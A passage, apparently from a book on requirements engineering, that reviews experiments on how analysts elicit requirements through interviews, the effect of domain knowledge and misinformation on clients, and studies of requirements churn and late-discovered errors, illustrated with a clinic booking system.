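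Pitts and Browne (2007) had a more encouraging result on this point. They asked 54 professional analysts, each with at least two years' experience, to work out the requirements for a similar shop. The analysts first held an open interview, then a second one using either general questions or "procedural" prompts, fairly specific questions meant to counter the mental obstacles that make analysts overlook things. Analysts who used the procedural prompts gathered more requirements, covered more categories and found more requirements within each category. According to Aranda and colleagues, the analysts could choose between the two kinds of prompt, so part of the difference may come from who chose which.

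Agarwal and Tanniru (1990) asked 20 graduate students and 10 experienced practitioners to find out how an expert makes capital budgeting decisions. With open interviews, the practitioners elicited about 9% more decision rules than the students, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students who used a structured interview did significantly better than practitioners who used open interviews.

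Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about whether a good list of questions can replace experience. The researchers built their structured interview from an existing model of business decisions, so the students had somebody else's knowledge of the field as well as a structure. And the practitioners used only open interviews, so the experiment can't show whether they would have gained just as much from the list. A smaller experiment by Marakas and Elam (1998), with 20 students and professionals, fits the general pattern. A partly structured interview worked better than an open one, while experience made a difference of only about 3%, which was not significant.

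Prepared questions probably help because clients volunteer some subjects and not others. Burnay and colleagues (2014) compiled a list of topics from interviews with practising analysts, then asked people who had been users on software projects which of these they would mention unprompted. The users said they would bring up some groups of topics but not others, and more experienced users said they would volunteer more. The survey asked people to predict what they would say, so it may overstate how forthcoming they are.

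### When to stop asking

Analysts also have to decide when they know enough. Pitts and Browne studied *stopping rules*, the mental tests analysts use to judge whether the requirements are sufficient for development to continue. An analyst might stop when the last few answers have added nothing new, or after ticking off every item on a mental list.

The "nothing new" rule may be unreliable. Aranda and colleagues report from their earlier work that when an analyst interviews the same client repeatedly, the later interviews tend not to reveal new elements. The next experiments show that this can happen when the analyst has found less than half of what there is. When interviews stop producing anything new, the analyst can't tell whether the client has nothing left to add or the questions keep covering the same part of the clinic.

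### How much analysts find

Between 2007 and 2016 Aranda and colleagues ran ten studies, which they count as 14 quasi-experiments because some covered two topics. They are "quasi" because researchers can't assign people years of experience at random. There were 134 subjects, mostly master's students at the Technical University of Madrid, along with 21 researchers and practitioners at a conference. In most of the studies an analyst had a 30-minute open interview with a client, played by one of three people, and then up to 90 minutes to write a report in any format. The researchers compared the report with a list of everything there was to find.

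The two topics were a battery-recycling plant, which was unfamiliar to nearly everyone, and an instant-messaging system, which was familiar to everyone. Each topic had a list of concepts (such as "battery" or "delivery note"), processes (such as crushing the button cells) and requirements for the software, with 51 items for recycling and 54 for messaging. On average, the reports covered 42% of the recycling list and 35% of the messaging list.

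These averages don't show how similar the reports were. Of 88 analysts who looked into the recycling plant, 85 reported that it dealt with batteries and 81 that a machine separated them. Only seven mentioned mercury, and only one reported that somebody has to enter a collection note when a transport firm takes the waste away. On a map of the plant's concepts and processes, the items that most analysts noticed cluster around a few central ones. Aranda and colleagues suggest, as a working hypothesis, that analysts start from whatever is most important and move to things directly connected with it, but find it hard to get to more distant topics. If this is right, prepared questions help by directing analysts to those topics.

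This overlap matters to anyone thinking of sending a second analyst. Suppose two analysts each find 40% of the items. Their joint coverage is

40% + 40% − overlap

Two interviewers who each find 40% of the items could together have anywhere from 40%, if they found the same items, to 80%, if they found entirely different ones. Their separate coverage figures therefore don't show whether the second interview added nothing or doubled the number of items found.

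The counts for the recycling plant's 12 processes allow a rough estimate of how many two analysts would report between them. An average analyst reported 44% of the processes. If all 12 were equally easy to notice, two analysts working separately would together report about 69%, since the probability that both miss a given process would be 0.56 × 0.56, or about 0.31. With the actual counts for each process, they would report only about 59%, because both tend to notice the separator and miss the collection note. On the same assumptions, even ten analysts would miss about two of the 12. It would be better to give the second analyst different questions, or have them talk to the driver who collects the waste.

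### What experience adds

In *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and colleagues tested whether veterans do much better than students. They used 12 of the 14 quasi-experiments, so the two papers are based largely on the same evidence. They examined how coverage varied with years spent interviewing, working on requirements, developing software and working in industry generally.

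For the recycling plant, none of these made a detectable difference, and together they accounted for 2% of the variation between analysts. A preprint by Aranda, Dieste and colleagues (2024) reports that analysts with no more than a year of interviewing experience covered an average of 44% of the list, those with two to four years 36%, and those with five or more 43%. Among Pitts and Browne's professionals, who had 11 years' experience on average, the correlation between experience and the number of requirements found was also small, at 0.075, so experience accounted for about half a percent of the variation.

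For the messaging system, each year of interviewing experience was associated with 4.4 percentage points more coverage, and each year in industry with 2.6 points less. Neither result quite reached statistical significance, and only 29 people gave enough information to be included in the analysis. Only one analyst in the messaging group reported five or more years of interviewing, so this is weak evidence about very experienced interviewers. Still, it makes sense that practice at interviewing would help more than years of other work.

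Who played the client seems to have mattered more. Aranda and colleagues estimate that replacing one of the three clients with another changed coverage by about 20 percentage points. They couldn't fully separate this effect from the language of the interview, because one client spoke his native Spanish while the others usually worked in English. But if clients differ this much in how readily they give information, a manager who wants good software might do more by preparing for the interview herself than by paying for a senior analyst.

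Practice with feedback also helps interviewers correct some mistakes. In an experiment that Aranda and colleagues summarise, Ferrari and others had 43 students conduct a role-played interview, then review their own and their classmates' mistakes before conducting another. The students improved most on mistakes with an obvious remedy, such as failing to summarise at the end or to ask probing questions. Their manner with the client improved less, and reviewing did not fully correct their tendency to leave out certain questions. One would expect this if interviewers find it hard to notice what they have left out, and their classmates may well overlook the same questions.

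### Losing things between the interview and the page

An analyst whose report covers 42% of the list may have learned more than that. To separate learning from writing, Aranda and colleagues removed the interview from their last two studies. Fourteen students listened to a recording that described everything about the recycling plant, and ten listened to one about the messaging system. Each group's recording lasted less than seven minutes, and the students had 20 minutes to pause it and replay any part. They then wrote a report and answered a questionnaire about the items on the list.

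| How the analyst learned and reported | Recycling plant | Messaging system |
|---|---|---|
| Interview, then written report | 42% | 35% |
| Recording, then written report | 56% | 35% |
| Recording, then questionnaire | 67% | 71% |

The students who heard about the messaging system included half as much information in their reports as they could give when asked. Aranda and colleagues conclude that low coverage comes mainly from the written report, not the conversation.

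That seems right for the messaging system, though the questionnaire may exaggerate the gap, because it reminded people of things they had half forgotten and anyone who has used a phone could guess some of the answers. Familiarity may also explain why the reports left so much out, since people may not bother to write down that users can receive messages. The recycling results are more mixed. Hearing the full description raised the reports from 42% to 56%, so the interviews had missed some of the information, and only 11 percentage points separated the report from the questionnaire. The groups were also small, and the students who heard the recordings had not conducted the interviews.

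Even so, the advice is easy to follow. A programmer who works only from the report could ask the analyst about the clinic before asking the manager again, because the analyst may know the answer but not have written it down.

### Wrong guesses that turn out to be useful

The 34 staged interviews by Ferrari and colleagues give some evidence of how an interview gets to something neither person planned to discuss, which counting items on a list can't show. 96% of the ambiguous fragments from the domain experts, and 91% of those from the software engineers, led to something new.

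One client was an art historian who wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists. The analyst assumed that the photographs of the paintings were digital, and asked whether they were JPEG or TIFF. The historian wondered whether this was important, then explained that there was no digital archive and that many of the pictures existed only on paper in specialised photo libraries. He had known this all along but had not thought it relevant. The analyst's specific, wrong assumption led him to mention it, which an open question about "the data" might never have done.

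Ferrari and colleagues explain such moments by proposing that an analyst builds up a picture of the client's world during an interview. The analyst tries to interpret what the client says, then checks whether it fits the picture, and asks if either step fails. With the domain experts, 30% of the ambiguities arose because the analyst couldn't interpret the words, often because they were technical terms, and another 21% because the meaning clashed with what he believed about the field.

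A misreading goes unnoticed when it fits what the listener already understands, as with the baby swing. Saying assumptions aloud, even those that seem safe, can expose such misreadings, as the analyst did by accident with the photographs. A clinic's receptionist who is told "I'll send the reminders to the mobile numbers on file" can object if that is the wrong thing to do. But this works only if one of the people involved knows that the assumption is wrong. In another interview, the client wanted a smart lift and discussed its functions and safety at length with the analyst, but neither mentioned that someone would have to certify it.

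### Clients who answer everything

In most of these experiments the client was unusually easy to deal with. In *Identifying Moderator Variables Through Requirements Elicitation Experiments Limitations*, Carrizo, Dieste and López reviewed the limitations of five interview experiments, including those by Agarwal and Tanniru, Browne and Rogich, and Marakas and Elam. All five took place in laboratories. Some had a single session, a single problem domain or a single interviewee, and role-playing was a recurring concern. Agarwal and Tanniru also had no reference list of the rules, so they could show that one group found more rules than another but not what share of the rules each group found.

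In the Madrid experiments, the people playing clients studied the list in advance, answered every question fully and were not allowed to lie. Only one of the clinic's kinds of unstated need could easily occur in these interviews, the kind a client would gladly mention but nobody asks about. No client resembled the doctor who hides his operations or the nurse who can't explain how she knows who won't turn up. An analyst interviewing people like them might cover less than 42% of what matters. But a real analyst has more than half an hour, and can visit the clinic and talk to the receptionist as well as the manager.

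The researchers also simplified the problems so that students could handle them in the time available, leaving out business rules, conflicts between stakeholders and qualities such as speed or security. This may be one reason why experience made so little difference. Experienced people might be better at noticing that two doctors want different things, or at getting an evasive client to talk, but neither skill would have raised their scores.

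Aranda and colleagues accept that their results apply only to strict questions and answers. They write that in a freer setting, requirements are "not gathered but created" between the analyst and the people involved.

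## Experiments on analysts who know the client's field

Suppose the clinic manager can choose between an analyst who has never worked in health care and one who has installed booking systems at a dozen clinics. The experienced analyst knows about walk-in patients, hospital letters and blood thinners before anyone mentions them, and is the closest human parallel to an AI system that knows more about medicine and scheduling than the manager does. The experiments suggest that she would do better with the experienced analyst, as most writers on requirements assume, but that his advantage in finding requirements is fairly small. They also show that an analyst can change what a client says, which matters more when the analyst sounds like an expert.

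### How knowledge of the field could help or hurt

The veteran should be able to ask more specific questions. A newcomer might ask how the clinic keeps its records, while the veteran would ask who copies new prescriptions from the hospital's letters and how long that takes. The answer would have revealed that letters wait in the tray for two weeks.

*The role of domain knowledge in requirements elicitation via interviews* (Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi, 2012) lists several other possible benefits from earlier research. One is that the analyst can recognise what Guindon called *inferred constraints*, which nobody states but which follow from the client's description and knowledge of the field. If the manager says that removing a mole takes half an hour, an analyst who knows that someone must clean the room afterwards can infer that the software shouldn't book two operations back to back. Knowledge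 of similar systems may also prompt the analyst to ask about things the client has forgotten.

The same knowledge could do harm, because an analyst who thinks he knows the answer may not ask the question. He may also get stuck on familiar solutions, which psychologists call *fixation*. Hadar and colleagues describe experiments by Wiley in which people who knew a field well searched too narrowly when a problem called for a creative solution. Warning them not to rely on their knowledge didn't help when the problem contained misleading cues. People who knew a little about the field found the correct solution more often than those who knew the most.

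Hadar and colleagues cite research in which experts overestimated how well they had understood a text in their own field, while non-experts judged their understanding more accurately. An analyst with this tendency might end the interview too early. But Pitts and Browne found that analysts did best when they stopped after working through a mental list of topics, and an analyst who knows the field should have a better list. The veteran's list would include hospital letters, but it would include the empty slot at 11:40 only if he had seen another receptionist keep one.

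### A small gain in coverage

In *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and Juristo tested whether domain knowledge helps by having the same analysts investigate both familiar and unfamiliar topics. They could then compare each analyst's results on the two kinds of topic, so differences in general ability mattered less.

Fourteen master's students in Madrid each held two client interviews in September 2012. The first was about a messaging system, which the researchers expected the students to know. The second, three days later, was about the battery-recycling plant, which the researchers expected to be new to them. In January 2013, after a course on requirements engineering, 13 of the students returned for two more interviews, first about an unfamiliar system for trading shares and then about a more familiar topic, a kiosk where students enrol at a university.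 The half-hour interviews, reports and scoring followed the pattern of the other Madrid studies, and each list had 50 to 54 items. Two people played the client, client A in English and client B in Spanish.

| Topic | Expected to be familiar? | Average coverage, client A | Average coverage, client B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging system | Yes | 28% | 48% |
| Battery recycling | No | 25% | 51% |
| Share trading | No | 40% | 62% |
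| University enrolment | Yes | 46% | 85% |

When the researchers analysed each round separately, they found no statistically significant effect of familiarity with the topic. When they combined the rounds and allowed for the order of the interviews, familiarity raised coverage by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 12.0), or about four more items on a list of about 50.

Other differences were much larger. Students who interviewed client B covered 26.7 points more than those who interviewed client A, and coverage was 20.9 points higher in the second round than in the first. Aranda and colleagues attribute the gain between rounds mainly to the course, which is plausible, but the topics also changed, and the new ones may have been easier. As in the other Madrid studies, the language of the interview may also explain part of the difference between clients. The experiment still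 suggests that managers shouldn't expect an expert's knowledge to make up for a bad interview, but given these other possible explanations, it doesn't show that a forthcoming client helps more than three times as much as a knowledgeable analyst.

A real expert might gain more than 7.3 points, since these students knew messaging and enrolment mostly as users rather than from installing such systems for many clients. Aranda and colleagues also note that their interviews simulated only the first contact with a client, and that knowledge of the field might matter more later.

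However, the scoring favoured knowledge in two ways. An item counted if it appeared in the report, whether the student had learned it from the client or already knew it. The researchers also didn't penalise wrong assumptions, because they counted only the items on their list. A student who filled a page with features the client didn't want would have scored as well as one who left them out. So if knowledge leads analysts to make assumptions, the scores would have reflected only the correct ones.

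The length of the interviews is weak evidence that something like this may have happened. They averaged about 24 minutes on familiar topics and 30 minutes on unfamiliar ones. Aranda and colleagues note that interviews would be shorter if knowledgeable analysts inferred some of the client's needs instead of asking. They would also be shorter if these analysts covered the same questions faster.

The students were poor judges of what they knew. Ten of the 13 said they were familiar with share trading, which the researchers had chosen because they expected it to be unfamiliar. In interviews afterwards, all of them conceded that they didn't know the field. Some had been thinking of the technology, since the system was a mobile application, or of what they had seen on the television news. The students who claimed to know share trading also covered less of it than those who didn't. A manager who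 asks an analyst whether he knows her business should probably also ask what he has done in it.

### What knowledgeable analysts ask

There is more direct evidence that knowing the field changes the questions analysts ask. Hadar and colleagues studied mock interviews by final-year information systems students in two successive years, with 27 students in the first set and 31 in the second. The topics were a university library, a law firm, university registration and biomedical experiments. The researchers used a questionnaire to classify each student as knowing a lot or a little about the topic. They then sorted the student's questions into general ones that would suit almost any system, such as how many people will use it, and specific ones that depend on the field, such as "What happens when a reader does not return a book on time?"

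In the mock interviews, students who knew the field asked an average of 2.6 specific questions, compared with 1.7 for those who didn't. The gap was wider when small teams of students interviewed real clients for their graduation projects. The nine teams that knew the field averaged 4.7 specific questions, and the 12 that didn't averaged 1.0. Both differences were statistically significant. The number of general questions didn't differ significantly in either setting, so students who didn't know the field didn't make up for asking fewer specific questions by asking more general ones.

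In the second year of mock interviews, everyone who knew the field asked about university registration and everyone who didn't asked about biomedical experiments, so the topic may explain part of the difference. Hadar and colleagues also didn't measure whether the specific questions uncovered more requirements. Those questions probably did to some extent, given how much the art historian revealed when an analyst asked whether his photographs were JPEG or TIFF. But one extra specific question in an interview of about eleven questions would fit with a modest gain in coverage.

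The researchers also collected 239 remarks from students about how knowledge, or the lack of it, had affected their interviews. In 222 of them, students described benefits, most often that knowledge helped to focus the questions. The other 17 described harms, and 15 of those came from students who knew the field. People who lack knowledge apparently find it hard to imagine how it could hinder an interview. One student had skipped questions that seemed trivial, and realised later that this had "basically decided the answer for the customer".

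Five professional analysts, with eight to 16 years of experience, worried more about these harms than the students did. All five agreed that knowledge of the client's field can give an analyst a fixed point of view, and four agreed that analysts miss information because a question seems too obvious to ask. "Sometimes I don't even let the customer complete the sentence," one admitted, adding that their guess at the rest was sometimes wrong. Five people are too few to show how common this is, but they had little reason to invent a fault of their own.

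The analysts who worked for consultancies also gave a commercial explanation. Copying the previous project is the quickest way to get paid, so an analyst may not want to find out how the current client differs. Training analysts to avoid bias wouldn't remove that incentive. The clinic manager would need some way to tell that she was getting the previous clinic's system, but she has never seen that clinic.

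### Adding someone who doesn't know the field

If experts skip the obvious questions, a team could include someone who has to ask them. Berry, who also devised the stop-sign example, has argued for this since 1995. He had helped to write specifications in fields he knew nothing about and did better than he expected. He recommends that a team have at least one expert in the client's field and one "smart ignoramus", a capable person who knows nothing about it. Ignoramuses have no assumptions about the field, so they are more likely to notice an inconsistency or ask about something everyone else takes for granted.

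Niknafs and Berry, in *The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements engineering activities*, found an earlier version of the idea in the record of a 1969 NATO conference. A speaker named Burkinshaw wanted an "intelligent ignoramus" to read a system's documentation and find the holes in it. He added, "Unfortunately intelligent people don't stay ignorant too long".

To test the idea, Niknafs and Berry needed a topic that some people knew and others had never thought about. They chose word processing for documents that mix a right-to-left language, such as Hebrew or Persian, with a left-to-right one. Teams of three had a half-hour tutorial, then spent half an hour listing ideas for what the software should do. Evaluators judged which ideas were relevant, feasible and innovative, using a single list that didn't show which team had produced each idea.

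An initial experiment with 19 teams suggested that including people who didn't know the topic helped. Niknafs and Berry then ran a second, which brought the total to 40 teams, ten each with zero, one, two and three such members. The larger sample did not confirm the effect, though their abstract describes the combined results as giving "some support" to mixed teams. The mix of members had no statistically significant effect on the total number of ideas, or on the number that were relevant, feasible or innovative. It did matter for two of these measures in combination with the members' experience and education, but some combinations had too few teams to conclude much from this.

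The raw numbers favor ignorance more than the statistical tests do. Teams with no ignorant members had a median of 12 ideas, while teams with three had a median of 31.5. But the teams also differed in education: everyone on the entirely ignorant teams had a background in computer science, compared with about one in three people on the entirely knowledgeable teams. Education did have a significant effect on the total number of ideas and on how many were feasible or innovative, so the ignorant teams may have had more ideas because they knew more about software.

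With only ten teams of each kind, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit. It tested something rather different from Berry's argument, because an ignoramus is supposed to help by asking about what an expert or a client has left unsaid, and the brainstorming teams had no client to ask. Berry could still be right about the clinic, where a newcomer might ask the receptionist why she never fills the 11:40 slot, which a veteran would assume is her coffee break.

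The newcomer would have to be willing to ask elementary questions. Niknafs and Berry suggest that someone who confuses ignorance with stupidity may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. The fear has some basis. Aranda and colleagues cite other researchers who argue that such questions take up time and damage an analyst's credibility with the client.

Another experiment that people sometimes cite in favour of ignorance seems to measure something else. Kristensson, Gustafsson and Archer asked 47 people for ideas for new mobile phone services. According to Aranda and colleagues, the group included 12 professional developers, 16 computer science students treated as advanced users, and 19 ordinary users who studied subjects such as business. The ordinary users' ideas were more original and valuable, but the developers' and computer science students' ideas were easier to carry out. Aranda and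 colleagues suspect fixation, meaning that people who knew what phones could do may have limited their ideas to that.

The ordinary users, however, were also potential customers. They may have lacked technical knowledge, but they knew what they wanted a phone to do, which is the kind of knowledge a client has. The result therefore supports hearing the client's ideas before an expert explains what is feasible more than it supports hiring an analyst who knows nothing about the field.

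### When clients repeat the analyst's mistakes

Besides failing to ask questions, an expert may build something other than what the client asked for. In a field study, McAllister asked users and developers what caused misunderstandings about requirements. According to Hadar and colleagues, both groups said the main causes were that developers didn't understand the business and that the two sides lacked a common language. Less often, both groups said that developers made assumptions when they should have asked. Users added that developers thought they knew better, and built the system they believed users needed instead of the one users had requested.

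Ignorance was the more common complaint, so we shouldn't conclude too quickly that the manager should avoid the veteran. Departing from a request isn't always a mistake either. A good analyst might well have offered the manager something better than the text-message reminders she asked for. The users' complaint shows that they noticed and resented the difference, but it doesn't show whether they or the analysts were right.

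Clients don't always notice. Appan and Browne (2012) studied the *misinformation effect*, people's tendency to recall misleading information received after an event instead of what they saw or learned at the time. Suppose the receptionist knows that hospital letters wait about two weeks before anyone enters them. The veteran has mostly worked at clinics with electronic links to the hospital, and he mentions in passing that new prescriptions reach the list the same day. Half an hour later he asks how up to date the list is, and she says it is usually right to within a day. She believes this because she now remembers his version, and he takes her answer as confirmation.

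Appan and Browne tested this by introducing false information while eliciting requirements from users. The users' requirements became less accurate. The effect was stronger in interviews than in surveys, as the researchers had predicted from work in social psychology. The false information concerned facts and beliefs that the users had acquired through their own experience, which is the kind of knowledge an analyst most needs from the client.

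This complicates the case for interviews, since the comparisons that favoured them mostly measured how much an analyst found. The people who played clients in Madrid were unlikely to adopt an analyst's mistake because they had studied the right answers, which a real receptionist would not have done. An interview may get more requirements from her than a survey would but make some of them less reliable, and these experiments don't show how much accuracy would be lost for each additional requirement.

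It also complicates the advice that analysts should say their assumptions aloud. That worked with the art historian, but he was answering a direct question about something he could hardly be wrong about. A false remark probably does more harm when it passes unnoticed as background, or when it concerns something the client remembers only vaguely. Neither study tested this, but if it is right, it would make sense for the analyst to ask the receptionist how long the letters take, write down her answer, and only then mention how other clinics do it. This order matters more for an analyst who knows the field than for a newcomer, because his mistakes will sound plausible and the client has good reason to believe him.

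Clients can also agree to something without believing it. *The Role of the Abilene Paradox in Group Requirements Elicitation*, by Appan, Mellarkod and Browne, demonstrated this in group sessions. In the *Abilene paradox*, each member of a group thinks everyone else wants a plan, so they all agree to it in public while disagreeing in private. If the veteran proposes online booking at a staff meeting, the doctors, the nurse and the receptionist may all agree because each thinks the others want it. Unlike the receptionist who misremembers the letters, these people still know what they think, so the analyst could find out by talking to them one at a time.

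### Discovering, persuading and replacing

Suppose the veteran's specification includes a rule that patients with long-term illnesses should see the same doctor each time, which the manager didn't mention when they first met. The manager reads the specification and signs it. This could have happened in at least three ways.

The analyst may have *discovered* a need that was already there. Perhaps he asked what happens when a patient with diabetes rings up, and the manager said she hates it when diabetic patients have to explain themselves to a new doctor. The old diary might show that the receptionist has been matching patients to doctors for years.

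The analyst may have *persuaded* the client. She had only wanted patients to see somebody quickly, but he told her what other clinics had gained from the rule and that it would make some patients wait longer. She thought about it and changed her mind, and she can still say what she used to want and why she gave it up.

Or the analyst may have *replaced* the manager's need with another. He may have written in this rule without asking her because his last dozen clients wanted it. Her wish for speed would then have disappeared from the project without anyone deciding to drop it. She may have signed because he was the expert, or because she had come to believe the rule was her own idea.

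The specification and the signature look the same in all three cases, so the client's approval doesn't show which one occurred. It would help to have a record of what she wanted before the analyst made any suggestions, and to ask her what she would give up under the rule. If she can't name anything, he probably hasn't persuaded her of much. He can check facts, such as how long letters wait in the tray, by looking at the tray.

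The experiments cover these outcomes very unevenly. The 7.3-point gain in coverage concerns only discovery. Niknafs and Berry counted ideas that no client had accepted or rejected. Appan and Browne showed one way replacement can happen, when an analyst's error replaces the client's own knowledge. None of these studies measured how often an expert persuades a client of something the client is later glad of, which may be the main reason to hire an expert.

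An analyst's job often includes persuasion. If the manager has never thought about blood thinners, an analyst who knows the danger but says nothing for fear of influencing her has let her down. The professionals whom Hadar and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how far an analyst should go in persuading a client. One said that an analyst without knowledge of the field can't improve the client's processes. Another said that what needs improving "is for the customer to decide". These views are compatible if the analyst proposes the change and the client decides whether to make it, but the client has to know that she is making a decision.

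Persuasion is harder to tell from replacement when the manager has no view yet. If she has never considered whether continuity matters more than speed, the veteran has no earlier preference to overwrite, and whichever consideration he raises first may determine what she chooses. It would then be more useful to ask whether she heard a fair case for the alternative before she chose. The veteran is well placed to give her one, because he can describe a clinic that put continuity first, another that put speed first, and what patients at each complained about.

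## Records from real projects: changing requirements and errors found late

The people who played clients in the interview experiments worked from a fixed list of requirements. On a real project the requirements keep changing, and many companies log the changes. Researchers have used these logs to study how much requirements change, what causes the changes, and what it costs to find a mistake late.

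### Counting changes

The usual measure is *requirement churn*, also known as requirements volatility. Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell, in *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle*, define it for a given period as

churn = (added + deleted + modified) ÷ total requirements

Suppose the clinic's project has 30 requirements at the beginning of March. That month the manager drops online booking, because she has decided that she would rather have patients speak to the receptionist. The receptionist sees a trial screen and asks what has happened to her free slot at 11:40, so the analyst adds a rule to protect it. The regulator changes the consent form for minor surgery, so the analyst modifies the rule about what patients must sign. Churn for March is

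(1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 30 = 10%

The three changes had different causes. The manager changed her mind, the receptionist had needed the 11:40 slot all along, and the regulator changed the circumstances. Better questions in February might have uncovered the receptionist's need, but nobody at the clinic could have prevented the regulator's change. Churn doesn't distinguish between these causes. It would also be 10% if the manager had changed her mind three times, or if the analyst had only reworded three sentences. Most modifications at the company that Nurmuliani and colleagues studied were rewording of this kind.

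The figure also depends on the period. Nurmuliani and colleagues report overall churn of 6%, with a peak of 16.85% in May 2002, when engineers were finishing their reviews of the requirements. The 6% appears to be an average of seven monthly figures, which add up to about 41%. Holat and Tosun, in *Predicting Requirements Volatility*, instead counted change requests per requirement on an avionics project and left out deletions, which were rare there. The average was about 0.9, but 9,848 of the 22,771 requirements never changed. So it would be a mistake to rank projects by published churn without checking how each figure was calculated.

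Low churn isn't necessarily a good sign either. The clinic's rule about blood thinners would stay unchanged until someone noticed that the medication list was incomplete.

### Who or what causes the changes

Researchers have to find out why each change happened to learn more from the logs. Nurmuliani and colleagues examined one release of a large business product with about 180 developers. The release received 78 change requests over 16 months, and 42 of them concerned requirements. Of the 37 that asked for only one type of change, 21 added requirements, eight deleted them and eight modified them.

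Twelve of the 37 were classed as "design improvement", which mostly meant that developers had come to understand the product better, and only two as "missing requirements". The two categories seem hard to separate, because a developer who realises during detailed design that the product needs something has arguably found a missing requirement. The request forms also contained little about reasons, so the researchers had to consult other documents and interview managers. They concluded that the main causes were changing customer needs or market demands, developers' growing understanding, and the company's own policies.

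In a larger study, *Requirements change in complex technical systems*, Fernandes, Henriques and colleagues (2014) followed an aircraft gas turbine that Rolls-Royce developed over six years. The database held about 700 requirements for the whole turbine and more than 1,000 changes to them. The researchers sampled 61 changes from an early stage and 122 from a late one, and asked the engineers who had managed each requirement why it had changed.

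More than 80% of the changes had causes inside the company. The customer caused about 15% in both the early and late samples. In the early sample, the most common cause, at 23%, was "incomplete capture", meaning that engineers had written down a requirement but left out part of it, such as a target. In the late sample, it was "incomplete flow down", at 34%, meaning that the company had requirements on file from customers, regulators or its own business side but had not yet turned them into requirements for the turbine.

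Much of this delay came from the negotiations. By the end of the second year the customer and Rolls-Royce had agreed on about 75% of the customer's specifications, but they signed the full set nine months late. Engineers started working systematically through the specifications only after that, when prototype testing was near or already under way. Anyone who looked only at the rising number of requirements might have blamed the customer for adding them.

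The samples are small enough that each percentage could be off by several points. The "internal" category also includes some very minor changes, such as updates to cross-references, which made up 18% of the early sample and 13% of the late one. Leaving those updates out would raise the customer's share only to about 18%. The engineers were also judging their own company's work, but if they had wanted to protect it, they would have blamed the customer more often.

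Customers had a larger part in a government project that a software firm with offices in England and Ireland completed in August 2010. Over 16 months the firm logged 282 changes, which took 2,405 of the project's 4,222 days of work, and grouped them by source. Those that arose in the customer's own organisation took the most work on average, were worth the most to the customer, and were the hardest to foresee. But changes to the specification took up the largest share of the days spent on changes, 46%. The project manager thought the team could have found a larger proportion of these earlier, and more than half surfaced only when users tested the finished system.

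About 70% of the cost went on what the firm and its customer classed as opportunities to improve the system rather than corrections of mistakes. This classification isn't neutral, because it partly determined what the firm invoiced. The two sides sometimes disagreed about it, for example when the customer had expected a function that the documents never mentioned. The customer could say that the firm had missed something obvious, while the firm could say that the request was new.

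Few studies like these exist. For *Causes of Requirement Change*, Bano, Imtiaz and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2009. Of nearly 2,900 results, only five papers had evidence about why requirements change, including the one by Nurmuliani and colleagues. They divide the causes into *accidental* ones that a team could have avoided, such as leaving out an important stakeholder, and *essential* ones that it could not, such as a change in the market. They found too little evidence to show which kind is more common.

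Bano and colleagues count users' growing understanding of a system as essential. That seems right, but a team may be able to help users reach that understanding earlier. Their review includes figures from two Japanese projects, described by Tamai and Itou in 1993, on how often work in a later phase sent people back to an earlier one. In both projects, about 40% of these returns led back to requirements analysis. Most of them began in detailed design or later on the project without a prototyping phase, while nearly all began with the prototype on the project that had one. Two projects can't establish that prototypes caused the difference, but Easterbrook's remarks about users and early prototypes would lead us to expect it.

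### The fickle client

In the turbine project, which has the best data on causes, clients changing their minds accounted for a minority of requirements changes. More often, someone on the supplier's side had recorded a need badly, failed to pass it on, or come to understand the product better.

However, the records don't rule out the client as a cause of some of these problems. "Incomplete capture" could mean that the client explained everything and an engineer wrote down only part of it, or that the client left something out. When a client asks for something new in month ten, the log doesn't show whether she has just started to want it or has just noticed a need she always had. Suppliers wrote most of these records, and researchers mainly asked suppliers to explain them.

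Clients do sometimes cause constant change, particularly when one supplier serves many of them. *Requirements Volatility in Software Architecture Design* (Aaramaa, Dasanayake and colleagues, 2017) reports on 15 interviews from late 2014 at a company that sold software to businesses and consumers. The interviewees were all responsible for software architecture, the overall structure that the rest of a system depends on. They said the company found it hard to refuse big business customers, whose requests overrode other plans. But they also complained that some requirements were little more than a name, so developers and testers had to guess what the customer wanted.

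The interviews also show how these changes disrupted people's work. The company tried to plan two quarters ahead, but a quarter's schedule often held for only a couple of weeks. On one team, priorities could change daily, so the team stopped committing to work in advance and took whatever was next on the list. Requirements arrived so late that architects skipped design steps, which left *technical debt*, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder.

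People also lost track of the reasons for their decisions, because documents went out of date faster than anyone could revise them. "We don't really document the why, we document the what", one interviewee said. If nobody records why the clinic keeps 11:40 free, a programmer who finds the rule a year later may well delete it. Aaramaa and colleagues didn't measure these problems in hours or money, and they point out that changing requirements were not the only cause.

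### Needs that nobody wrote down

Change logs contain only what somebody eventually noticed, but practitioners also consider unnoticed needs a serious problem. In 2014 and 2015, people at 228 companies in ten countries answered questions about 21 common problems for NaPiRE, a series of international surveys about requirements work. Incomplete requirements came first, followed by poor communication between the project team and the customer. In a closer look at 14 organisations in Austria and 74 in Brazil, respondents in both countries ranked incomplete or hidden requirements among the most critical problems. These are opinions, and respondents could report only hidden requirements that eventually came to light, so the surveys can't show how many stayed hidden.

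*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examines errors that engineers found in the software of two space missions, Voyager and Galileo, while testing it together with other parts of the system. It concentrates on the 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. These errors arose most often because the documented requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed in order to work, or because people had misunderstood how the software connected with the rest of the system.

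A programmer could therefore follow the document exactly and still endanger the mission. The specification for the aircraft at Warsaw had the same kind of flaw, but on this project the engineers found the errors before the software went into use, by running it with the equipment it had to control. The clinic could do something similar by booking a few real patients, including one with a landline and one who sees a cardiologist, and following what happens to them.

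Even this kind of testing won't find everything. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, argue that people keep discovering requirements for complicated systems, such as spacecraft, after they are in use. They object to the phrase "requirements elicitation" partly because it can suggest that a good enough process would find every requirement at the start.

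### Does a late fix cost a hundred times more?

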